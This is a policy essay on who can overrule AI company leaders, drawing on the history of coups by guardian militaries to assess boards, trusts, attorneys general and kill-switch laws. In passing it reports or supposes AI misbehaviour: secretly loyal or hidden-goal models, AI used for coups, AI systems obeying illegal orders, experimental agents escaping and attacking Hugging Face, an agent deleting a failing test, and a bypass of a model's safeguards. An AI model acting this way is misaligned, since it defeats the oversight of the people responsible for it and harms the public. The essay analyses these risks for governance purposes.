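Turkey, Thailand, Pakistan and Egypt are a biased sample, because they are known for their coups. Anyone who studies only these four will find that guardian armies overthrow governments. A fair test also needs guardian armies that did not overthrow governments and non-guardian armies that did. Even on a generous count, the four countries account for fewer than one in ten of the 229 successful coups that Albrecht and colleagues list.

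Spain's 1978 constitution has a guardian clause, Article 8, which charges the armed forces with defending the country's territorial integrity and "the constitutional order", a role similar to the one Turkish generals claimed. On 23 February 1981 Lieutenant-Colonel Antonio Tejero and about 200 civil guards took the lower house of parliament hostage, while General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into Valencia. The plotters told other officers that King Juan Carlos supported them. The king telephoned the regional commanders to deny it, then appeared on television in uniform and ordered the forces to defend the constitution. The coup had collapsed by the next day, and its leaders went to prison.

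The clause neither stopped Tejero nor helped him much. Another article gives the elected government direction of the armed forces, and the king, their formal commander, contradicted the plotters. Spain was also lucky, since a different king might have hesitated. In November 2023 about fifty retired officers called for the removal of Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez, and serving commanders ignored them.

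Brazil allows a comparison within one country. Its 1946 constitution made the armed forces guarantors of the constitutional powers and of law and order, and the army seized power in 1964. Article 142 of the 1988 constitution uses similar words, but Brazil has had no successful coup since then. After President Jair Bolsonaro lost the 2022 election, he discussed with the service commanders how to overturn the result, and the heads of the army and air force refused to take part. In April 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Article 142 does not make the army an arbiter between the branches of government. In September 2025 it convicted Bolsonaro and several senior officers of attempting a coup.

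| Country and period | Guardian wording in law? | Coups |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey, 1961–2013 | Yes | Governments removed in 1971, 1980 and 1997; failed coups in 1962 and 1963 |
| Brazil, 1946–1964 | Yes | Army seized power in 1964 |
| Brazil, since 1988 | Yes | None successful |
| Spain, since 1978 | Yes | One serious attempt, in 1981, failed |
| Portugal, 1976–1982 | Yes | None |
| Chile, 1990–2005 | Yes | None, though the army put troops on alert in 1990 and 1993 |
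| Chile, 1932–1973 | No; the constitution required obedience | Army seized power in 1973 |
| Pakistan, since 1947 | No | 1958, 1969, 1977 and 1999 |

Guardian wording is therefore neither necessary for a coup nor enough to produce one. The table cannot measure how much the wording matters, because its successes are also a biased sample. Writers pick Spain and Portugal because they turned out well. Both were also much richer than Pakistan and wanted to join the European Community, which would have rejected a military regime. A proper test would record the wording of every constitution and compare the number of coups before and after each change in wording.

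### Cause or excuse?

The guardian role may be an excuse for coups, since some came before the laws that assigned it. Turkey's officers took power in 1960, before they wrote Article 35, and Egypt's army had removed two presidents before it got its guardian clause in 2019. Esen showed that Turkish officers with the same creed planned opposite coups in 1971. Money, promotions and fear of reform explain many takeovers without any appeal to duty, and coup makers change their public reasons to suit the times.

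Past coups may also explain much of what people attribute to doctrine. Political scientists have long found that poverty makes coups more likely, and that a country that has had one coup is more likely to have another. This "coup trap" could have produced the repeated coups in Thailand or Pakistan even if no general had ever spoken of saving the nation.

But an excuse can be a cause if people would not act without it. In McMahon and Slantchev's formula, c stands for the drawbacks of a coup for the general, and they let it reflect the country's institutions. A law that lets a general claim to be doing his duty, together with the expectation of an amnesty, lowers c. If c falls from 0.3 to 0.1, a general with a strength of 2 who would never have rebelled now rebels unless the threat is above 3.3, even though his motives have not changed.

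The guardian role can also help officers to act together. Most soldiers in a coup have to guess which side the others will join. Albrecht and colleagues cite Naunihal Singh's argument that junior officers fail because they cannot make a coup look as if it has already succeeded. When the top commander invokes a recognised duty, his orders look normal, so resisting them looks like mutiny. This fits Aydemir's failures and Evren's success. It is only a partial explanation, since top commanders also succeed in countries where nobody has given them a guardian role.

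The guardian role can help create the crises that officers later cite to justify intervening, because politicians who expect the army to rescue them have less reason to compromise.

The guardian role probably seldom gives officers their motive, but it often makes it easier to act on one. The clause probably matters less than who decides that the danger is real. In Turkey the commanders decided, and other officers usually went along with them. In Spain, Tejero also decided for himself, but the king and most commanders rejected his judgment. Spain's courts then punished him, whereas Turkey's generals granted themselves an amnesty.

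## 2023 to 2026: who can overrule the leaders of an AI company

Every coup described so far needed soldiers who would obey, and Aydemir failed twice because too few did. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove that need, and that a small group, or even one person, could use it to seize a state, including an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials.

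### How AI could make a coup easier

Davidson and his co-authors identify three risk factors, one of which is that AI workers could be loyal to a single person. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems replaced them, a leader would no longer need their consent. In one of the co-authors' scenarios, a government hurriedly buys military robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which takes priority, so in some situations the robots carry out illegal orders.

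A chief executive whose engineers are mostly AI systems could also tell them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would then build secretly loyal successors, until such systems were running military equipment. Researchers have already built models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Testers might not catch such a model if the company's technology was far ahead of theirs.

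The last is exclusive access. A few executives or officials could keep the strongest models for themselves and use them to hack military systems, design weapons or plan a takeover. They might not need to control a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out.

All three risks require AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and the first two also require institutions to hand important work to it. Davidson and his co-authors expect armies to be cautious about doing so, but think competition could rush them.

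They want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, to write similar rules into government contracts, to check models for secret loyalties, and to protect them with security that even senior executives can't bypass. They also want developers to share information and capabilities with several independent groups. They think governments should require all this by law, buy military AI from more than one supplier, and make sure that no single person directs enough military AI to stage a coup.

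Two of the three groups that Forethought's report warns about, heads of state and military officials, are also obvious candidates to oversee AI companies. Forethought proposes dividing the oversight, for example by giving the legislature its own technical experts. It concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power, but expects that no single person could remove others, such as government oversight of companies.

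### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman, November 2023

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 it set up a business to raise money, but the charity's board kept control of it. The directors owed their duty to the mission of making AI benefit humanity, not to investors. They could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote, and they chose their own successors. They would also decide when OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and its licence did not cover such systems.

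On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. The four were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman of the board. They said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no example.

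Brockman resigned the same day, and investors pressed for Altman's return. The dismissal endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. On Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. D'Angelo stayed on a new board with Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, while Sutskever, McCauley and Toner lost their seats.

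The board probably had the legal right to fire Altman. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the firing for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust rather than worries about the safety of OpenAI's products. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Toner has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

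The employees' letter is weak evidence that the board was wrong, because many who signed it stood to make a lot of money from the share sale. But the directors had given employees little reason to side with them, and could not make anyone work for a new chief executive. OpenAI's models also ran on Microsoft's computers.

### What OpenAI's overseers can do now

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

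OpenAI first had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the state law officers who supervise charities there. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office had secured concessions to protect the charity's assets and give priority to safety. Under these terms, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require extra safeguards or stop the release of a model even when the model passes the company's own risk tests, so the committee decides for itself when there is enough danger to act.

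Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board and this committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the public to judge all developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

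Christiano and the committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, are the only two of the Foundation's eleven directors who don't also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critique of the company. The critique argues that the other nine have a conflict of interest, because they supervise a company that they also help to run and that has strong reasons to maximise investors' returns.

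Fried, a governance expert quoted in Fortune (2026), has almost the opposite worry. He argues that the directors are no more constrained than those of 2023 were. He concedes that they will probably not "do anything crazy" soon, and the article reports that Altman picked the current board. But Fried thinks a structure like this has to work for decades, under successors who may be less friendly. His example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board spent years fighting its owner, Unilever. Both criticisms could be right, since a board that is too close to managers now could later answer to nobody.

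The committee is not publicly known to have stopped a release. The attorneys general have acted more visibly, mainly because of an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Bonta claims that the company ignored or missed earlier signs. Either way, a safety committee that relied on the company for information could not have intervened in time.

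Bonta opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware's Department of Justice also served a subpoena. California has since sued both OpenAI and the Foundation, which is meant to oversee the company.

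An attorney general can investigate, sue and enforce the 2025 terms, but needs a court order to make the company do anything. Voters in both states elect their attorney general and can replace them.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given a trust much of the power to overrule the company's leaders. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company. These trustees gained power in stages, and according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), they would choose one of five directors at first and eventually three.

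Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public, sets out the current rules. The trust owns a single special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, now four of seven seats. A company belonging to Anthropic's seven co-founders owns another single share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on nearly everything else shareholders decide, including who fills the other three seats.

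According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, issuing more stock does not dilute the founders' share. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use it, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. It disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, Anthropic completed the sale in November and expected to keep about $117 billion. The new shareholders can't outvote either the founders or the trust.

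The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). To overrule Dario Amodei, the chief executive, they would have to persuade or replace the directors they had chosen, and their directors would then have to win a board vote.

In early October 2026 they might have lost that vote. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that one of the trust's four seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. This left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but a tied vote would have left him in his job.

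The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. They also have a right to early warning of certain actions, such as handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else. It is less clear whether they can veto anything directly. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reported a few days before the filing that the trust could block important decisions under rules Anthropic had not disclosed. But loops knew only of the early warnings and supposed the trust would have to act on them through its directors.

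Some critics doubt that the trust could win a serious conflict. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued before the filing that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can still overrule the trust if the employees, who have their own class of share for certain votes, join them. If he is right, the leaders whom the trust oversees could help overrule it. Anthropic could defend such a rule on the grounds that trustees pick their own successors, so without it nobody might be able to remove trustees who became dangerous.

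Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its four members in October were the heads of a global health charity and a national security think tank, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, had left in August to become an Anthropic executive (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that Cuéllar had been lenient with the company, but a trustee who might later want a job there has a reason to avoid conflict with it. The pool of overseers is also small. For example, Christiano, one of Anthropic's first trustees, is now at the OpenAI Foundation.

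The trust has appointed directors of Anthropic, including the chief executive of the drug company Novartis in April 2026. It is not publicly known to have removed a director or reversed a decision by the company's leaders.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that when the founders go and their special share disappears, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. This makes a quick takeover harder but also makes directors less responsive to ordinary shareholders.

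### The Pentagon against Anthropic

The US government has tried to overrule Anthropic's leaders from outside. The company sold Claude to the Pentagon under contracts that prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Forethought had recommended terms of this kind.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events described in the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later an official ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

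The government had a good case for the contract term. Elected leaders answer to voters for what the army does, and it is strange for a supplier to decide which lawful operations soldiers may carry out. Feaver's principle that civilians have the right to be wrong supports this. But the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from someone else. By calling Anthropic a security risk, it also kept contractors from building Claude into the department's systems and warned other suppliers what might happen if they refused.

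Two courts then reached conflicting results. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a danger to the Pentagon. Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, but they are hard to reconcile on whether Hegseth was protecting his systems or punishing a critic.

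On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also complained that he had not provided the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

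The court had apparently not answered by 20 November. Morse expects it to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Until it acts, the secretary decides what counts as a risk, and judges have so far mostly deferred to him on this designation.

### Legal powers and physical control

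| Body | What it can decide | Who judges the trigger | What it physically controls | Who chooses or removes its members | Has it acted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board in 2023 | Dismissal of the chief executive | The board | Nothing | The board | Yes, but Altman returned within days |
| OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee | The company's directors; whether to release a model | The Foundation's board or the committee | Nothing | The Foundation's board | Not publicly known to have stopped a release |
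| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Whether to investigate, sue or enforce the 2025 terms | The attorney general, then a judge | Nothing, though courts can enforce orders | Voters | Subpoenas from both states and a lawsuit by California |
| Anthropic's trust | A majority of the company's directors | The trustees | Nothing | The trustees elect successors | Has appointed directors; not publicly known to have removed one |
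| The Pentagon | Whether it and its contractors may use a supplier's products in its systems | The secretary, with limited review by courts | The armed forces and its own networks | The president, with the Senate's consent | Excluded Claude in March 2026 |

Boards and trustees hold legal rights, but executives and employees run the models, and cloud companies own many of the computers. A new chief executive would have to get control of the systems from people who might prefer the previous chief executive, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023.

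Employees may not decide the next such conflict. Christiano cites OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to do all of the company's research within 18 months. A chief executive with such systems could run the company with far fewer people. Threatening to quit would then give employees much less influence, whether they sided with the chief executive or the board.

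## What the armies' record implies for a body that could overrule AI leaders

The bodies that can overrule AI company leaders are too new to have much of a record, so applying the history of guardian militaries to them is an argument by analogy. The coups and laws are facts, but nobody has tested whether conclusions drawn from generals also hold for trustees or agencies.

### Six features of guardian militaries

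Six features recur in the armies of Turkey, Thailand, Pakistan and Egypt, though no army had all six all the time. The list comes from armies that staged coups. The armies of Portugal and Spain have had some of the same features since those countries became democracies in the 1970s, but have not overthrown an elected government. An override body that shares these features therefore deserves suspicion, but it will not necessarily go wrong.

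Guardian militaries usually protected something vague. Turkey's Article 35 made the military responsible for protecting the Republic, and in 1997 the commanders counted religious schools among the threats to it. An override body with a duty to protect "humanity" or "safety" would have just as much discretion to intervene, because someone could argue that almost any decision at an AI company, from a price cut to an army contract, harms humanity. A charter could instead list the events that would allow the body to intervene, such as a release without the required tests. The list would miss dangers that nobody foresaw, which is a real drawback when the technology changes this fast.

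The armies also decided for themselves when intervention was justified. In Thailand, Article 44 let General Prayuth decide alone what counted as a threat. A board or agency overseeing an AI company would have similar power if it both declared a threat and ruled on whether the threat was real. Overseers must sometimes act on suspicion because proof may come too late, so they will nearly always make the first judgment themselves. The safeguard is a prompt review by someone else who can see the evidence and reverse the decision.

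Armies control the force needed to carry out their own decisions. When General Sisi announced President Morsi's removal in 2013, his soldiers had already detained Morsi, and he needed nobody else to enforce the removal. At an AI company, the comparable power comes from controlling the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computers that run it. An overseer that controlled both could use the models for its own purposes, which it couldn't do if it were only able to switch them off, though it could still do other harm.

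Generals who take power decide for themselves when to give it up. Ayub Khan announced in 1958 that martial law in Pakistan would last until it had served its purpose, and he kept it for more than three and a half years. An override body might similarly promise to hand a company back once its models were safe. But nobody can yet prove that a very capable model is safe, so the body might keep control indefinitely.

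Immunity afterwards is harder to judge, because overseers need some of it. A rule that nobody may ever sue or prosecute an AI company's overseers would resemble the amnesty that Turkey's junta wrote for itself, which lasted until 2010. But a trustee who could lose her house over an honest mistake would rarely overrule anyone. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) suggests judging risky decisions by how they were made, including whether people disclosed the evidence, admitted uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for this kind of review, so they have an interest in it, but the approach is a good one because it would protect honest mistakes and still allow bad faith to be punished.

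Finally, guardians rewrote the rules of their own appointment. Thailand's junta picked the senators who helped make its leader prime minister in 2019. Overseers of an AI company could similarly choose their successors or extend their terms. Anthropic's trustees already elect their successors. This keeps the company's executives from picking friendly trustees, but it would also let a bad majority choose successors like itself.

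The six features are probably not equally dangerous. Coups and guardian clauses have each occurred without the other, so vague wording alone seems to matter less than the other five. The power to judge for itself when to intervene and control of the decisive means look most important, because an army that had both could usually write itself an amnesty and new appointment rules later.

### Two American powers to halt a model

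A US government order has already taken a leading AI model offline. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department apparently relied on export controls, which usually restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) reports that Anthropic may have had as little as ninety minutes to comply, and that Fable 5 returned worldwide after nineteen days.

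*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of whether there was an emergency. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could turn the model into a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities. That looks like unequal treatment, but it does not prove a vendetta. Anthropic may have been the only company to refuse a request. The public cannot tell who was right without the evidence.

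The order to halt also became a bargaining tool. When the Commerce Department lifted the controls, it announced that Anthropic had agreed to coordinate with it on future models and to limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. These may be sensible precautions, but the two sides negotiated them in private while the company's main product was off the market.

Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their leadership in November, wants to pass the bill before this Congress ends. It was still in committee at the end of November.

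| Feature | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| Vague object of protection | It defines "covered incidents", such as ten deaths or $100 million in damage, but includes a system pursuing any goal its developer did not intend |
| Self-judged trigger | The secretary decides, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
| Control of the decisive means | The company keeps the switch, and the secretary can fine it up to $20 million a day for disobeying |
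| Self-set end date | Orders have no end date |
| Immunity afterwards | None, and the company can ask an appeals court to review an order |
| Rewriting its own rules | The secretary cannot change who appoints the secretary, but updates every year which companies and systems the law covers |

The bill's definition of an incident is too wide and too narrow. An AI agent that deletes a failing software test instead of fixing the fault is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended, so a secretary looking for an incident could probably find one. Yet the bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing and applies only to systems that companies offer to others. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the attack on Hugging Face in July began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI's lawyers could therefore argue that the bill does not cover the attack that prompted it.

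The appeal rules favour the secretary. A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the company loses the appeal. It can then go to court, whereas a Turkish prime minister could not challenge an army memorandum there. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers who want AI kill switches have left it "dangerously unclear" who may use them and when. Lieu's bill specifies who may. It gives the power to one official, who also decides whether the conditions for using it have been met.

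### Where the comparison fails

A board is more likely to fail through weakness than through overreach. It lacks an army's weapons and chain of command, and it relies on other people to enforce its legal rights. Armies also often have the public's trust, whereas few people could name a single trustee. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned within days.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) supports this. It graded the published safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that nine scored 10 per cent or less for oversight of risk by a board committee. In most of them the chief executive had wide discretion over whether to go ahead. The grades measure only documents, so OpenAI's score of 90 per cent does not show whether its directors would win another dispute with its chief executive. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who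 co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, told Filan that chief executives of AI companies face few effective checks in practice.

Overruling an executive is also a much smaller act than overthrowing a government. In many of the coups in the four countries, the army illegally removed elected leaders. A board that dismisses a chief executive is normally using a legal power, and it does not override voters' choice. The dismissal therefore needs less justification, and a mistake is usually easier to undo.

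These differences shrink as an override body gains physical control. An agency that held the weights and enough computing power would have its own means of prevailing, and one that commanded AI systems would have something like soldiers. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that nobody would then remain to refuse or delay unlawful orders. AI systems trained to obey an agency's director might all join the director's rebellion at once, unlike Colonel Aydemir's fellow officers. In McMahon and Slantchev's loyalty formula, the AI systems would add to the agency's strength, and immunity would lower the cost of rebelling.

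A government agency also starts out stronger than a board. The Commerce Department got Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 within hours without touching the company's computers, presumably because Anthropic expected the state to enforce the order.

### Two designs in the same crisis

Two invented bodies, each with five members, show how much the choice of powers matters.

Body A may take over an AI company when its members believe that the company's leaders or models endanger the public. It can dismiss executives and run the models until it judges that the danger has passed.

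Body B's only power is to halt a release or a training run for 30 days. It cannot run the models or dismiss anyone. The halt lapses after 30 days unless an outside court extends it, and Body B cannot use the same evidence to impose another.

Body B's limits have a precedent in American law. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that film censors could hold back a film only briefly before a court decided, and that the censors had to prove their case. A halt by Body B would end if a court did nothing, whereas an order under Lieu's bill stays in force if the secretary does nothing.

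The crisis begins when two engineers report that their company's next model is secretly loyal to the chief executive. He denies it. He plans to release the model in a week, and the army has agreed to buy it.

If the engineers' alarm is true, Body A does better at first. On the first day, its members lock the chief executive out, stop all use of the model and secure the training records. But they then control a very capable system with a hidden loyalty, and they need the company's staff to help them understand it. They also have no set date for leaving, and if they fix the model, a grateful public may not object when they stay another year to be sure.

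Body B stops the release, so the army does not get the model. But the chief executive still runs the company and can use the model internally, because the order only bars its release. He has 30 days to destroy evidence or ask the model for a better plan. Body B would need at least the power to make the company preserve evidence, a power that Lieu's bill includes. A court could extend the halt, but removing him would be up to the board or prosecutors.

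Suppose the engineers have raised a false alarm by honest mistake, because their test reacted to some stories in the training data about a machine that serves its maker. Under Body B, the company has lost up to a month and its customers have waited for nothing. Under Body A, the chief executive has lost his job and many of his staff may have left with him. To hand the company back, the members of Body A must admit that they wrecked it by mistake. They would find it more comfortable to decide that the danger has not quite passed, and nobody could overrule them.

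Now suppose the alarm is raised in bad faith. Three of the five members know the report is false, and they either want the models for themselves or have a friend at a rival company. Body A's charter gives them a lawful way to seize the company, and if the models are capable enough, they could use them to seize more. Under Body B, they can cause a month's delay, which might help the rival a great deal. They can also threaten a halt to extract promises.

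The Atlantic Council article proposes that the government send Congress a written finding within 48 hours and that an order lapse after 30 days without new evidence. This would make a bad-faith order harder to hide, but the government could apparently still renew its own order. A 30-day limit also would not have helped Anthropic in June, because the government lifted its order after 19 days. A company under a halt therefore needs a quick appeal as well as an expiry date. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, and a fast right of appeal.

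### How bad would a takeover have to be?

Some invented numbers help to compare the two designs. Count the extra harm that Body B allows in a true alarm, by leaving the chief executive in place, as 1. Suppose that a needless takeover by Body A does 0.2 more harm than a needless halt, and that a bad-faith takeover does W more harm than a bad-faith halt. Then Body A is the better design only if

(true alarms × 1) > (false alarms × 0.2) + (bad-faith alarms × W).

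| True alarms | False alarms | Bad-faith alarms | Body A is better only if W is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 19 | 1 | About 76 |
| 60 | 35 | 5 | About 11 |
| 40 | 50 | 10 | 3 |

If most alarms are true, Body A can be worth having even though a bad-faith takeover would be far worse than a leader left in place. But the share of alarms that are true depends on the body's design. Body A has more to offer people who want to control powerful AI, so they would try harder to join it than Body B, and more of its alarms would probably be raised in bad faith.

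The result depends most on how well a halt works. If Body B cannot stop the chief executive from using his model to seize the state, leaving him in place is about as bad as a bad-faith takeover. W then falls to about 1, and Body A does better in every row. The case for a limited override body therefore depends on a halt that a determined leader cannot ignore.

### Can a halt stop a determined leader?

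Contracts and fines may not be enough to stop an AI company. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who favour starting with voluntary contracts, admit that a contract "binds least when it matters most", because a company facing a costly stop can withdraw from it or move the work abroad. Fines restrain the richest companies least. A company that earns $500 million a year from its AI, the lowest amount Lieu's bill covers, takes in about $1.4 million a day and could not survive a fine of $20 million a day for long. One that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and could pay the fine. Neither a contract nor a fine would deter a leader who expected to control the government soon.

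The alarm may also come too late. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. AI systems can act in seconds, so a body that meets weekly could be defeated before it had a quorum.

Most of these weaknesses have remedies that do not need Body A. A law could require the cloud companies that own the computers to cut off power to a halted model, without giving them or the overseers the right to run it. Judges could hear urgent cases within a day, and a separate court order could suspend an executive who defied a halt. Davidson suggested to Filan that armies could buy AI from two companies, so that one company's system controlled a robot and the other's could shut it down. A secret loyalty in one system would then be less useful, because the other would probably not share it.

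None of this would stop a leader who already commanded AI systems able to defeat the police and the army. Body A would probably fail against him too, because its right to take over the company is also a legal right that somebody has to enforce. The exception is if Body A already held the models, but then it would itself be the danger. A body of either design would have to act before the leader controlled such systems.

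Overseers may also have enough power but not use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Switzerland's bank regulator, which worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. They want overseers to record their decisions not to act, and to test a stop before they need it. A halt that expires automatically might also help, because it is easier to order a 30-day delay than something that will destroy a company.

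### Would it be safer to have no override?

A reader could conclude from the armies' record that nobody should have the power to overrule an AI company's leaders. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) explains that leaving the final decision to developers has some appeal because they often know more than anyone else about what their models can do and how they might fail, and can respond before a dangerous ability spreads. The paper also objects that this concentrates power in the developers.

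That objection is stronger when the six features are applied to a chief executive. He may have a mission as broad as benefiting humanity, decide for himself what endangers it, control the models and choose the people who supervise him. If nobody can overrule him, he resembles a guardian general more closely than most boards do. After 2016, Turkey's president took over much of the power that the army had lost, so removing one guardian did not give the country better checks on power. The record supports strict limits on overseers, but it gives no reason to trust a leader who has no overseer.

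Some company leaders accept this, at least in principle. Rozenshtein notes that Dario Amodei had argued, days before the Fable order, that the government should be able to block the release of models that outside testers found too dangerous. Amodei also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and the order showed why he wanted it. Strict rules can suit a leading company if smaller rivals find them harder to meet, but these rules would also bind Anthropic.

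### Who would choose the overseers?

When Forethought's report on coups appeared, one reader suggested that a cynical leader would respond to the danger by installing allies to supervise AI companies, so that any coup would come from the leader's own side. Another reader replied that only one small group can win this way and no faction should expect to be that group, so all of them would do better to prevent coups together.

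That reply should persuade factions that are unsure of winning, but a party already in power may expect to win. Pakistan's 27th Amendment, for example, let the government pick the first judges of the new constitutional court. *Major judicial and constitutional reforms*, from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), finds that the amendment also increased the government's influence over judicial appointments. JURIST raises the concern that judges will now worry about their careers when a case involves powerful people. Body B depends on its outside court, so a faction that controlled both the body and the court could make a 30-day halt permanent.

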